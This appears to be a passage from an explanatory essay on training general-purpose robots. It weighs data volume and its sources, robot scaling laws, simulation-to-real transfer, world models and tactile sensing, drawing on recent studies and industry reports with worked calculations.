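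In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton replied with his own calculation. His target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's Llama 2. He assumes a robot records ten camera frames a second and counts each frame as one token, because it mostly repeats the frame before. One robot running nonstop would need over 6,300 years to collect that much data. Paxton multiplies this by ten to allow for downtime and useless recordings, rounds up to 70,000 years, and divides by 1,000 robots to get 70 years. He then adds ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for every year of robot data, divides by ten twice, and gets 0.7 years.

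The last step is too optimistic. One year of robot data plus ten of simulation and ten of video makes 21 years, not 100, so the answer should be 3.3 years unless each kind of data makes the others more valuable, which Paxton says he is assuming. His target is also about a tenth of the amount of data the biggest models now use. Still, most of the reduction comes from using more robots, which suggests that the 100,000-year figure mainly reflected how few robots were recording in 2025. He thinks such a fleet would cost about a billion dollars. He worries more about the variety of the data than its volume, because laboratories and factories are too uniform.

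Some roboticists doubt that collecting more data is the right goal. In a 2025 debate described in MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Aude Billard argued that physical tasks vary endlessly, so a system trained on ever more data without any underlying structure would be brittle. Daniela Rus replied that nobody can write down the physics of tasks like folding laundry, so robots have to learn them from data. Her colleague Russ Tedrake added that as his team collected more demonstrations, robots began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers used to program by hand.

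Goldberg, who moderated the debate, expects learning from data to win eventually. In the meantime, he proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data while they work.

### Where the data can come from

Teleoperation gives the most precise records, because the robot logs the position of every joint along with the video. Equipment is no longer the main obstacle. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton prices a mobile kit with four arms at a bit over $30,000, about what a single arm cost when he was in graduate school. But Goldberg points out that eight hours of work still produce only eight hours of data. According to Generalist, operators also move more slowly and less fluidly, partly because of delay and a poor view.

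The company's alternative is its handheld grippers, which it calls "data hands" (*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*). They record video and small movements while a person does an ordinary job, without a robot present and at closer to normal speed. But the recordings contain little about how to use five separate fingers and nothing about the motors of the robot that will eventually do the job. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues also object in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that handheld devices get in the way of natural work.

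A head-mounted camera gets in the way less. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, she sells herself to robots"; 易, 2026) describes a seamstress whose factory pays her an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear one. The Chinese retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years, with up to 600,000 participants. According to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026), NVIDIA has a million hours and released a tenth of them in November 2026. The company Lightwheel had already released 100,000 hours of its own, the subject of the podcast episode *Ep#102* (Paxton, 2026).

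An unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimated that capturing an hour of video costs about 100 yuan and preparing it for training costs another 500 to 700 yuan.

Video also leaves out force and touch, and the positions estimated from it are uncertain. On three test sets, the software that Kareer and colleagues used to track hands misplaced the joints by 2.5 to 5 centimeters on average. Most of that error came from misjudging where the whole hand was, since it fell below one centimeter once the estimated hands were aligned with the real ones. Kareer and colleagues didn't try to estimate how far a hand was open, and had the robot learn gripping from robot data instead. YouTube is even harder to use. Goldberg says it holds about 35,000 years of video, but that current methods can't extract precise three-dimensional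 movement from it.

Datasets that include touch are much smaller. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of recordings of people at work, with video, body and finger movements, and touch. NVIDIA's public release is a thousand times larger.

Robots already at work record real contact and real mistakes while customers pay for the work they do. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. These robots handle many different packages but do nearly the same thing with each one. Most factory robots do even less varied work, and their owners save little of the data.

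| Source | Who or what each hour requires | What is realistic | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An operator and a robot | The robot's own movements, with exact joint positions | Most of what a person would feel; natural speed |
| Handheld grippers | A person with a device | Contact with real objects at near-normal speed | Separate fingers; the robot's own motors |
| First-person video | A person with a camera, then costly preparation | Ordinary work in ordinary places | Force, touch and precise hand positions |
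| Robots at work | A robot good enough to sell | Contact, including failures | Tasks that robots can't do yet |

The data that is easiest to collect leaves out what Brooks considers essential. A company can therefore collect enough hours of data to close Goldberg's gap while making little progress on jobs that depend on force.

### What a robot scaling law measures

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 a week. It also reported a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its training data grow:

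L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, the broad first stage of training. L is the model's error on one kind of job, such as handling clothes, after further training on a set of jobs. D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements.

Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−α, so α determines how quickly the error falls as data are added. If α were 0.3, halving the error would take about ten times as much data. If it were 0.1, it would take 1,024 times as much. Both values are invented. A company that knows α can estimate whether the next improvement is worth the money.

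The error here is the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement in a recording it hasn't seen. It is related to how well a robot does the job, but doesn't measure that directly. If the robot picks up a shirt by the left shoulder when the person in the recording used the right, the error is large, though either might work. Closing its fingers slightly too late adds very little error but can make it drop a glass. Small errors also add up when a robot acts on its own, because each one puts it in a position slightly different from any in the recordings.

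Generalist also tested its models on real robots, and the evaluators didn't know which model they were judging. More pretraining led to higher success rates, even when the models had only 5.6 hours of data on the task. These results are better evidence than the formula, which predicts error rather than success.

It also holds only under certain conditions. Models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) soon stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. The type of data mattered more than the amount. When Generalist combined two kinds of recordings from one supplier, the resulting model predicted movements slightly worse than models trained on either kind alone, though it did better on a second measure.

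Others have found similar trends for video of people. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology news desk, Figure trained four models of the same size on increasing amounts of human data. Error fell smoothly with each doubling of the data, and Figure accurately predicted the error of the model trained on the most data before training it. But the largest dataset was only eight times the size of the smallest. 陈 (2026), in *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？*, reports a talk by Yuke Zhu of NVIDIA on the EgoScale project, where performance rose by about the same amount each time the data doubled, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

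None of these trends shows how far it will continue, or whether a small enough error would let a robot clean a kitchen. A scaling law also can't be used to predict what better sensors would add, since it describes only the kind of data it was fitted to.

### When human recordings start to help

Human video is useful only if robots can learn from it despite having different bodies from people. Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech tested when they can. They recorded people with a camera on the head and one on each wrist, tracked their hands, and treated each hand as the end of a robot arm. They added no special step to match people to robots, such as disguising the hands as grippers.

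They then further trained the company's π0.5 model on equal shares of human data and the most similar robot data. Each of the four tests included something that appeared only in the human recordings.

| Test | What only people had shown | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put three bottles on a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Put away a necklace and hair clip | An unfamiliar bedroom | 25% | 50% |
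| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in two cartons | Sorting them by color | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show the share of attempts in which the robot finished the whole job, and the last two show the share of items it put in the right place. Each result comes from 20 to 40 attempts. The gains are impressive given that the human recordings totaled only 14 hours across the four tests.

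But the gains depended on what the model had learned before. The team repeated the tests with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety of rooms and tasks in their data for the robots being tested. Human data didn't help at 0% or 25%, but it helped substantially at 75% and 100%, and even more when pretraining also included other types of robot. On the bedroom test, human data brought no gain up to 50% and may even have done harm.

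Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that in an egg-sorting test, adding pretraining data beyond about 60% of the total no longer helped a robot that had never seen the eggs sorted. The extra data did keep improving what the robot learned from watching people sort them.

The team's explanation is that a model with little pretraining represents human hands and robot grippers as unrelated, while one with varied pretraining represents them similarly. Plots of the models' internal states fit this explanation, but they show only that the two changes occurred together.

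The robots learned more from people about what to do than about how to do it. In the spice test, the share of attempts that failed because the robot chose the wrong action fell from 39% to 6%, while the share that failed from clumsiness fell only from 29% to 23%. In the bedroom test, clumsy failures rose from 12% to 26%, probably because the robot now got far enough into the task to fumble. Clumsy failures did fall sharply in the egg test. These results are roughly what Brooks would expect from data that doesn't record force, though they also show that a robot can learn a good deal that isn't about force.

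Other developers have found human data useful without so much robot data first. Generalist's GEN-1, released in April 2026, used no robot data in pretraining and then about one hour of it per task. Less than 1% of EgoScale's data came from robots, although EconoTimes notes that this included matched demonstrations by people and robots. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, trained on more than 400,000 hours of human video, raised average progress on 72 tasks from 50% to 70%, according to 易. The threshold that Kareer and colleagues found may therefore apply mainly when human data are scarce. If so, a relatively small amount of robot data could make a very large human dataset useful, and most of Goldberg's 100,000 years could come from people.

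### How long 100,000 years would take

GEN-1 learned from half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years of continuous experience. That is more than the single year in Goldberg's comparison, but less than a thousandth of 100,000 years.

Figure is collecting data much faster. In August 2026, *Introducing Index* described the company's app, which pays people to film chores and other work. Figure had paid $15 million for 16 million videos, a little under a dollar each, and was receiving 30 minutes of video every second. By September the reported rate was 35 minutes, or 2,100 seconds, of video per second. At that rate, Figure was gaining 2,100 years of experience per calendar year and could match GEN-1's dataset in about ten days.

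That rate requires only 2,100 people to be filming at any given moment. The app's 44,000 weekly users could plausibly have produced the August rate by each filming for about seven hours a week.

If Figure kept collecting 2,100 years of video per year, it would reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years. If the rate doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 during the sixth year, rising from 65,100 to 132,300. But the August number included videos that Figure later removed as poor, fraudulent or repetitive, and the September number probably did too. If half the material were unusable, collecting 100,000 usable years would take 95 years at the constant rate, but only about one year longer than before with yearly doubling. The forecast therefore depends much more on growth than on today's rate.

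Money may be a tighter limit than time. EconoTimes gives a cost of 600 to 800 yuan an hour for filming and preparation. At that rate, 100,000 years of video would cost between 530 and 700 billion yuan, or about $75 to $100 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. Figure has committed over $1 billion to data and computing for the year from August 2026. Automation should make preparation cheaper, but a company would need strong evidence that the data worked before spending on that scale.

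### A four-year-old's 16,000 hours

A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four (11 × 365 × 4 = 16,060). GEN-1's dataset is about 31 times as long. Yet a four-year-old can walk into a house she has never seen, find the toy box, work out how to open it and take out the toy she wants from under the others, without anyone having to collect an hour of examples for each step.

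If a robot could learn as efficiently as she does, companies would already have far more hours than they need. Goldberg's target is in effect based on the assumption that robots will be as inefficient as language models, which get about 55,000 times as many hours of material as she has been awake. Current methods may be that inefficient, but physical skill can be learned from far less experience. A better way of learning could bring the date forward by decades without any more recording.

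The comparison is unfair to GEN-1 in some ways. Evolution shaped the child's hands and brain before she was born, whereas Generalist trained its model from scratch. She also spends many of those hours sitting in a car or being carried, while the people in the recordings do skilled work, some of which she couldn't do. But her experience has advantages that the recordings don't give a robot. She feels what she touches, chooses what to try next, sees the results of her own actions, and learns in the body she will go on using.

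Total hours are therefore a poor measure of physical experience. The seamstress's thousandth hour at the same machine probably teaches a model very little that her first hundred didn't. Figure reports that 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places, which makes those hours more useful for a home robot than 1,000 hours of sewing. Generalist AI already tracks a more informative measure, which is how much data each new task needs. After more than eight months of pretraining, GEN-1.5 learns some simple tasks from five minutes of examples.

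## Whether simulation can stand in for real experience

Simulated robots gain experience far faster than people with cameras can record it. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training one part of a humanoid's software in more than 200,000 simulated worlds at once. Even at real-time speed, these worlds would produce about 550 years of practice a day and pass Goldberg's 100,000 years in six months. Simulation can therefore supply enough experience, but its value depends on whether the skills still work on real objects and how much a robot can learn about those objects without touching them.

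### From simulator to robot

Simulation-to-real transfer usually takes four steps:

1. Engineers build the simulator. They enter the robot's shape, weight, joints and motors, add some objects, and let a physics engine calculate many times a second how everything moves.
2. The policy practices by trial and error in thousands of copies of this world. A hand that drops a simulated cup loses points, and nobody has to sweep up.
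3. Each copy gets different settings. The software picks friction, mass, lighting and the delay between command and movement at random, a technique called domain randomization.
4. Engineers run the finished policy on the physical robot, ideally with no further training.

The third step is there because no simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy that practices in only one simulated world comes to depend on that world's mistakes. If it works in thousands of different worlds, reality may look like one more variation. Training searches for the policy π that maximizes

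J(π) = E_{ξ∼P}[R(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one set of random settings, P is the distribution these sets come from, R is the total reward the policy earns under ξ, and E is the average over all such sets.

Suppose a robot has to hold a 300-gram cup between two fingers. The cup weighs about 3 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 1.5/μ newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup. Let μ be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 with equal probability, and let the reward be 1 for holding the cup, minus 0.05 for every newton each finger applies. A policy that always presses with 3 newtons drops the cup when μ is 0.25 and averages 0.52. A policy that always presses with 6 newtons never drops it and averages 0.70. The best policy starts gently and tightens until the cup stops slipping, and it averages 0.82.

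Randomization therefore favors policies that adjust to the object, provided the robot can tell that the cup is slipping. But it prepares the robot only for the range engineers chose. A wet cup with a μ of 0.1 needs a grip force of 15 newtons, more than any of these policies had to use in training.

### OpenAI's hand

The best-known test of this method used a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI. In 2018, researchers there trained it in simulation to turn a block to any orientation they requested. In 2019, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues moved on to the Rubik's Cube in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. An ordinary program worked out the solution, so the hand only had to carry out the moves.

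In 2018 the team had set the random ranges manually. For the Rubik's cube, training began in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real robot hand, and an algorithm then adjusted the ranges. It repeatedly pushed one setting to the edge of its range, then widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (the real value is about 9.8), and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. Over several months, the policy gained about 13,000 years of simulated experience with this one object.

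On the real hand, the best policy completed solutions of 15 face turns in 60% of ten trials and the hardest solutions, which take 26 turns, in 20%. In those trials, sensors in the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to read the angles from camera images, the rates fell to 20% and 0%. The hand handled disturbances surprisingly well, though. It could still make several moves while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or while someone poked it with a plush giraffe.

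The effect of randomization is clearest in the network that located the cube in camera images. Randomization raised the network's error in judging the cube's orientation from 4 to 6.5 degrees in simulation but cut it from 129 to 7.8 degrees in reality.

Akkaya and colleagues also returned to the block, counting how many turns in a row the hand completed, up to a maximum of 50:

| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
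|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Each real average comes from only ten trials, but the scores in simulation were clearly a poor guide to performance on the robot. The third and fourth policies did about equally well in simulation, but one did five times as well as the other on the robot. The 2018 policy got much worse within a year, presumably because the team had changed both the hand and the simulator.

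Since then, this kind of training has come to require much less computing. OpenAI used 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines for the Rubik's cube. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares methods for training a robot hand on six tasks, each with a limit of 48 processor-hours. These tasks, which include turning a cube by 90 degrees with the fingertips, are easier, so the amounts of computing aren't directly comparable. The newer hand also has touch sensors in its fingertips, whereas OpenAI's policy received no touch readings.

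### Why walking transfers better than handling

Simulation has transformed how robots learn to walk, but *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that it has had much less effect on how they handle objects within the hand.

Walking is well suited to simulation because the manufacturer knows the weight and shape of every part of the robot, the feet mostly meet hard ground, and the robot can correct a slightly misjudged step with its next one. A recent example is Figure's Helix 02, which has three layers. The top layer interprets instructions, and the middle layer turns camera images, touch and joint readings into target positions 200 times a second. The bottom layer, System 0, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced.

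Figure's System 0 learned by imitating more than 1,000 hours of human movement entirely in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In Figure's demonstration, the robot spends four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, walking across a kitchen with dishes in its hands and closing a drawer with its hip. A single demonstration can't establish a success rate, but it shows that balance learned in simulation can work on a real robot. Figure attributes only System 0 to training in simulation, not the layer that guides the fingers.

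Handling objects is harder to simulate because small details of contact decide what happens. When OpenAI's team first modeled the Rubik's cube with perfectly sharp pieces, the faces jammed unless they were almost exactly aligned. Beveling the edges by less than 1.5 millimeters fixed the problem. *ConCent* (2026) argues that randomization has fundamental limits when the simulator gets this sort of structure wrong. If a simulated plug has no latch, varying its friction will not teach a robot to push until the latch clicks.

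Soft materials are also hard to simulate, because a cable or sleeve can bend in countless ways. So are touch sensors, because their readings depend on how the robot's skin deforms against the object. *Closing the Reality Gap* also lists motors as a source of error, because the current flowing into a motor doesn't correspond neatly to the force at the fingertip. Its remedy is to simulate touch on a large scale, measure the relation between current and force, and include the remaining uncertainty about the motors in training.

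This gap seems to be narrowing. *Dex-X* (2026) compared simulated and real runs of a touch-sensing hand and found similar patterns in when each finger made contact and how hard it pressed. The real wrist's path differed from the simulated one by 2.83 centimeters on average, but varied by less than a centimeter between real runs. The simulator's error was therefore consistent, so engineers can measure and correct it more easily than random error. An uncorrected offset of that size might not spoil a folded towel, but it would make plugging in a cable very difficult unless the robot could sense the socket and adjust.

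### Gears, cables and apples

At the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, NVIDIA presented handling objects as the next use for simulation. *Practice Makes Precise*, the company's announcement (Docca, 2026), says researchers are now using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. NVIDIA's tools can also simulate cloth and how a strawberry gives under a robot's grip.

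The most detailed results come from *GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a finalist for the conference's best paper award. The team created all their training data on computers. They placed a virtual person with the robot's proportions next to a virtual object and had a video generator show the person picking it up. Because they knew the size and position of everything in the first frame, they could recover the movements in three dimensions and fit them to a humanoid robot. They then used reinforcement learning in a physics simulator to turn the movements into motor commands, and finally trained a policy that works from a head camera.

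The real robot picked up the five objects it had trained on in 84% of attempts, and five new ones in 80%. There were only ten attempts per object, and results varied a lot between objects. The robot picked up a tea box and an unfamiliar spray can all ten times, but an apple only six times and a lint roller five. A separate policy climbed stairs in 90% of attempts.

These are good results for a robot with no real-world practice, but the tasks required little finger control. The policy could only open or close each hand, using preset finger positions. The paper's simulated tests also show that handling objects takes more than moving the body accurately. Without the part of the system responsible for handling, the robot copied the intended body movements slightly more accurately, but its success at moving objects fell from 81.4% to 39.7%.

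The simulator also provided the contact forces on the robot's fingers, which cameras could not. Part of the system received these forces during training, and the final policy learned from that part's behavior. Sadjadpour and colleagues' robot hands had similarly benefited from contact during training without needing to sense it afterwards.

GR00T 2, which NVIDIA introduced at the same conference, was instead pretrained without simulated data. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* ("NVIDIA's summer, winter for embodied-model companies?"; 易, 2026) lists the model's pretraining data as 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. On 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before, the model succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstration, 71% with one and 95% with five, which together amounted to less than three minutes of robot data. Docca's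 announcement describes the result without demonstrations as completing 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, which is also true but makes the model sound twice as reliable as it was.

So even a company that makes robot simulators relied on real recordings for its general model. The model then practices particular jobs in simulation. The company MicroAGI, for instance, is using simulation to train GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables. Using both seems sensible, because recordings cover a wide variety of tasks and a simulator lets a robot fail at a single task thousands of times.

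Developers also test robots in simulators, which can hide problems. According to 易, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, completed 74.8% of the tasks in the simulated test RoboLab-120, but took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action. A simulator can pause while a model chooses an action, but a real plate sliding off a table would keep moving.

### Simulators learned from video

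A world model predicts what will happen next from patterns in its training data, without anyone programming the physics. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It predicts a compressed description of the next moment instead of every pixel. A robot using the model chooses a movement by predicting the results of several and picking the one whose result should best match a picture of the goal. LeCun argues for this kind of planning.

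The world-action models of 2026, including GR00T 2, predict upcoming images and the robot's movements together. If the robot is about to insert a part into a slot, the model predicts both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. Human video can teach the model what happens on contact, even though the video contains no motor commands. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* reports that GR00T 2 succeeds more than twice as often as the leading vision-language-action models on unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places, though adapting it to a different robot body still takes more training.

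World models can also produce training data. NVIDIA's *R²D²* describes DreamGen, a method that uses a world model to generate many new robot movements from a few real demonstrations. The company's *GR00T N1.5*, trained partly on such data, succeeded in 38.3% of attempts on 12 tasks for which NVIDIA had collected no teleoperation data, compared with 13.1% for its predecessor. The two models differ in other ways, so the generated data may not account for all of the improvement. The newer model had also trained on generated examples of those same tasks, so they were not new to it.

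The main weakness of world models is that their errors build up. To look further ahead, a model has to treat its own last prediction as if it were real. Suppose each step adds a new error e and enlarges the existing error by a fraction g. After n steps, the error is

E_n = (1 + g)E_{n−1} + e

If each simulated step adds 1 millimeter of error and increases the existing error by 10% (both figures are invented), the total error is 16 millimeters after ten steps and about 1.2 meters after fifty. Without the 10% growth, it would be 5 centimeters after fifty. Errors can grow especially fast when objects are in contact. For example, a cup a few millimeters further over the edge of a table may fall instead of staying put.

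A robot can limit prediction errors by taking a new picture every few steps and predicting again from there. This works well for reaching toward a cup, but is less useful for deciding which dish to move first on a crowded table, where the consequences may come twenty moves later. It also can't help when a model is generating practice material, because there is no real scene to photograph.

One solution is to check the videos with a physics simulator. Xie and colleagues used the video generator only for what a person would do, and the simulator for what would happen as a result. They still had to discard a fair number of generated sequences. A simulator makes errors too, but its rules keep a cup in existence when a hand covers it, whereas a video model has only learned that cups usually stay there.

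### What a simulator can teach

A simulator contains only the physics that its makers or its training data put in. That still leaves a great deal to learn, just as someone who has read the rules of chess still has to learn to play well. OpenAI's simulator had no instructions for handling a stuck cube, but the policy trained in it learned to shift its grip and try again.

The policy also picked up information about the cube that it had not been given. Akkaya and colleagues tested this by training a small network to predict, from the policy's memory, whether a simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. The predictions were near chance at first, but more than 80% were correct after the hand had turned the cube for a few seconds. Predictions of mass were correct only 50 to 60% of the time.

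The policy for the plain block kept more information about mass than the policy for the Rubik's cube. The researchers suspect that this is because the first policy tossed the block to turn it, while the second moved the cube more deliberately. If they are right, a robot learns about weight when weight affects what it should do, and a simulator can provide tasks where it does. This is a small step toward conceptual grounding, since the robot discovers a property by handling something and uses what it finds. The robot is still far from having the concept "heavy", which also applies to suitcases and saucepans.

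Other parts of our physical concepts depend on facts about the real world that a simulator may leave out. Domain randomization can even mislead a robot about these facts. If the software sets shine and friction independently, a glossy floor is no more slippery on average than a dull one. A robot trained there could learn to react to slipping, but it would also learn that a floor's appearance doesn't predict how slippery it is. People expect wet tiles to be slippery, and that expectation is part of their concept of wet tiles. Engineers could add the connection to the simulator, but only because someone had already learned it from real floors.

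A simulator resembles text in that people wrote it to describe the world, so Floridi and colleagues could fairly say that its meaning is borrowed from them. But unlike a book, it responds to what the robot does, which is enough for Tan and Jaiswal to count a virtual body as embodiment. Inside the simulator, the robot can discover that its grip is too weak for the simulated cup, but not that real cups are more slippery. A world model trained on video could learn that people tend to slip on wet floors, though the video wouldn't record how hard their shoes pressed against the tiles.

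Real experience can correct such errors without replacing all the simulated practice. After a robot has handled a real cup, engineers can adjust the friction in the simulation and run another thousand simulated years of training. How much time this saves depends on the object. A few slips may be enough to estimate the friction of a cup, but measuring how a crumpled shirt stretches, folds and catches on itself could take longer than teaching the robot with a real shirt.

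## Whether robots need a human-like sense of touch

A simulator can supply the forces on a robot's fingers during practice, but in a real kitchen the robot has to measure those forces itself or work without knowing them. Brooks doubts that it can do without this information, mainly because of how people use their hands.

### What a hand senses

According to Brooks, the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans* lists four main types, and *Surface strain measurements of fingertip skin under shearing* gives the approximate share of each in the fingertip.

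| Receptor | Share | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Meissner | 50% | Faint vibrations, 5 to 50 per second, as when an object begins to slip |
| Merkel | 25% | Steady pressure, edges and shape |
| Pacinian | Under 10% | Fast vibrations, 200 to 300 per second |
| Ruffini | Most of the rest | Stretching of the skin and the direction of a force |

Sensors in muscles and tendons add to the sense of touch. Muscle spindles sense how far a muscle has stretched, and Golgi tendon organs sense the tension in it, which is part of how a person feels the weight of a suitcase.

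People can lose one of these senses and keep others. *Innocuous pressure sensation requires A-type afferents but not functional ΡΙΕΖΟ2 channels* tested seven people with a rare genetic condition who couldn't tell one point on the skin from two points 20 millimeters apart. They could still judge the pressure of a cuff on the leg as well as people without the condition.

The match experiment came from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first of two videos that Brooks describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anesthetized, she repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box and can't pick up one that has fallen on the table. She eventually gets one from the box, fumbles it into position and lights it after about 28 seconds. She could still see and feel with the rest of her hand and her muscles.

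This evidence comes from one person, who had relied on her fingertips all her life. A robot that had never had a sense of touch might learn to do the job differently. *FELT* (2026) includes a robot version of this comparison, with 20 attempts at each of four tasks, such as inserting a tube and wiping with an eraser. A policy trained with touch succeeded 63% of the time on average. When the researchers replaced its touch readings with zeros, it succeeded 36% of the time, while a policy trained on cameras alone succeeded 45% of the time. Removing touch from a system that relies on it therefore exaggerates the disadvantage of a system trained without it. The camera-only policy still did clearly worse than the one with working touch.

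### How robot sensors compare

One kind of touch sensor has a small camera behind a soft gel, which films how the gel deforms. Others use a grid of points whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, or magnets in a soft skin whose movements change a magnetic field. A contact microphone picks up vibrations. Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TacO*, compared six sensors, including these four:

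| Sensor | Measuring points | Readings per second | Response time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gel and camera | 320 × 240 | 60 or 120 | 0.13 s | $965 |
| Pressure grid | 12 × 32 | 20 to 100 | 0.17 s | $35 |
| Magnetic skin | 5 | 100 | 0.03 s | $35 |
| Contact microphone | 1 | 44,100 | 0.04 s | $27 |

A human fingertip has up to 241 touch fibers per square centimeter, according to *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping*, which puts them about 0.6 millimeters apart. The gel sensor's measuring points are closer together than that, while the pressure grid's are 2 millimeters wide. But the gel sensor is too slow to match the skin's sensitivity to vibration, because recording 300 vibrations per second takes at least 600 readings per second by Shannon's theorem. Only the microphone is fast enough, and it can't locate the vibration on the finger.

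Robots can also estimate force from how hard their joint motors are working, somewhat as people do from their tendons. The sensors for this are well protected, but motor current is an unreliable measure of fingertip force, and Brooks argues that some sensing has to happen in the skin that touches the object.

Durability is harder to compare because most tests are short. When Zorin and colleagues pressed each sensor repeatedly for up to an hour, the resting readings of the pressure grid and the magnetic skin drifted, and the gel sensor's readings changed as the soft material settled. These tests don't show whether a sensor would survive a year of washing dishes, and a damaged sensor wouldn't heal as skin does. Most sensors also cover only the fingertips, whereas a person's palm senses touch too, with about 58 touch fibers per square centimeter.

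### Why touch data is hard to pool

Data from different touch sensors, unlike pictures from different cameras, isn't similar enough to train the same network. A gel sensor produces an image, while a magnetic skin produces a few force measurements. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls these differences a major obstacle to building large datasets.

One solution is to record the same contact with different sensors, so that a network can learn which readings correspond. *Heterogeneous Tactile Transformer* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.6 million matched frames from four sensors.

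Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*, collected nearly 5,000 hours of touch recordings, two-thirds of them from people wearing sensor gloves. They mapped every sensor's measuring points onto a standard fingertip, hid 80% of the points, and trained a model called LingBot-Touch to predict, from the rest, its own internal description of the complete recording. They tested it on a robot hand with a type of magnetic sensor absent from the training data, which did include other magnetic sensors. Its estimates of fingertip force were off by 1.3 newtons on average, compared with 0.8 on a familiar sensor. An earlier touch model, FTP-1, was off by 3.7 newtons on the unfamiliar hand, even with an adapter trained for that hand.

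Given the same total hours of data, however, a model trained on one sensor usually did better on that sensor than a model trained on a mixture, especially at locating the point of contact. Pooling helps mainly because no single sensor has enough data. Even 5,000 hours of touch data is very little compared with video. At the rate reported in September, Figure receives that many hours of footage in less than two and a half hours.

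### The same robot with and without touch

The clearest comparison comes from the Toyota Research Institute. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of policy on the same demonstrations and varied only the sensors. Every version had cameras viewing the scene, and some also had a wrist camera, touch pads on the gripper, or both. Each figure comes from 60 attempts.

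| Task | Scene cameras only | With wrist camera | With touch | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

The bag task resembles Brooks's example of a bag pocket, but the robot only had to get the marker out, not tell several objects apart. A well-placed camera provided about half the benefit of touch. Touch made no difference when the robot just had to put a rigid block in a box.

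In *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a robot system with and without touch, all with a wrist camera. Across three tasks, including turning a test tube in the gripper and inserting it in a holder, touch raised success from 58% to 79%. They also tested different kinds of information from a gel sensor's images separately. Sideways stretching of the gel was the most useful on its own, with 74% success, compared with 67% for the shape and depth of the contact. That difference could be due to chance, since each version made 90 attempts, but it makes sense for tasks where the main danger is slipping.

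Adding touch can also make a robot perform worse. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added touch readings to Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and its average score on 12 tasks fell from 17% to 6%. Their own model first plans a short movement from camera images, then uses touch to revise it several times as the robot carries it out. This is close to what Brooks suggested people do. On six of the tasks, the model scored 65%, compared with 42% for a version without touch, though these scores give partial credit. It reached only 47% at opening a lock and 35% at screwing in a light bulb.

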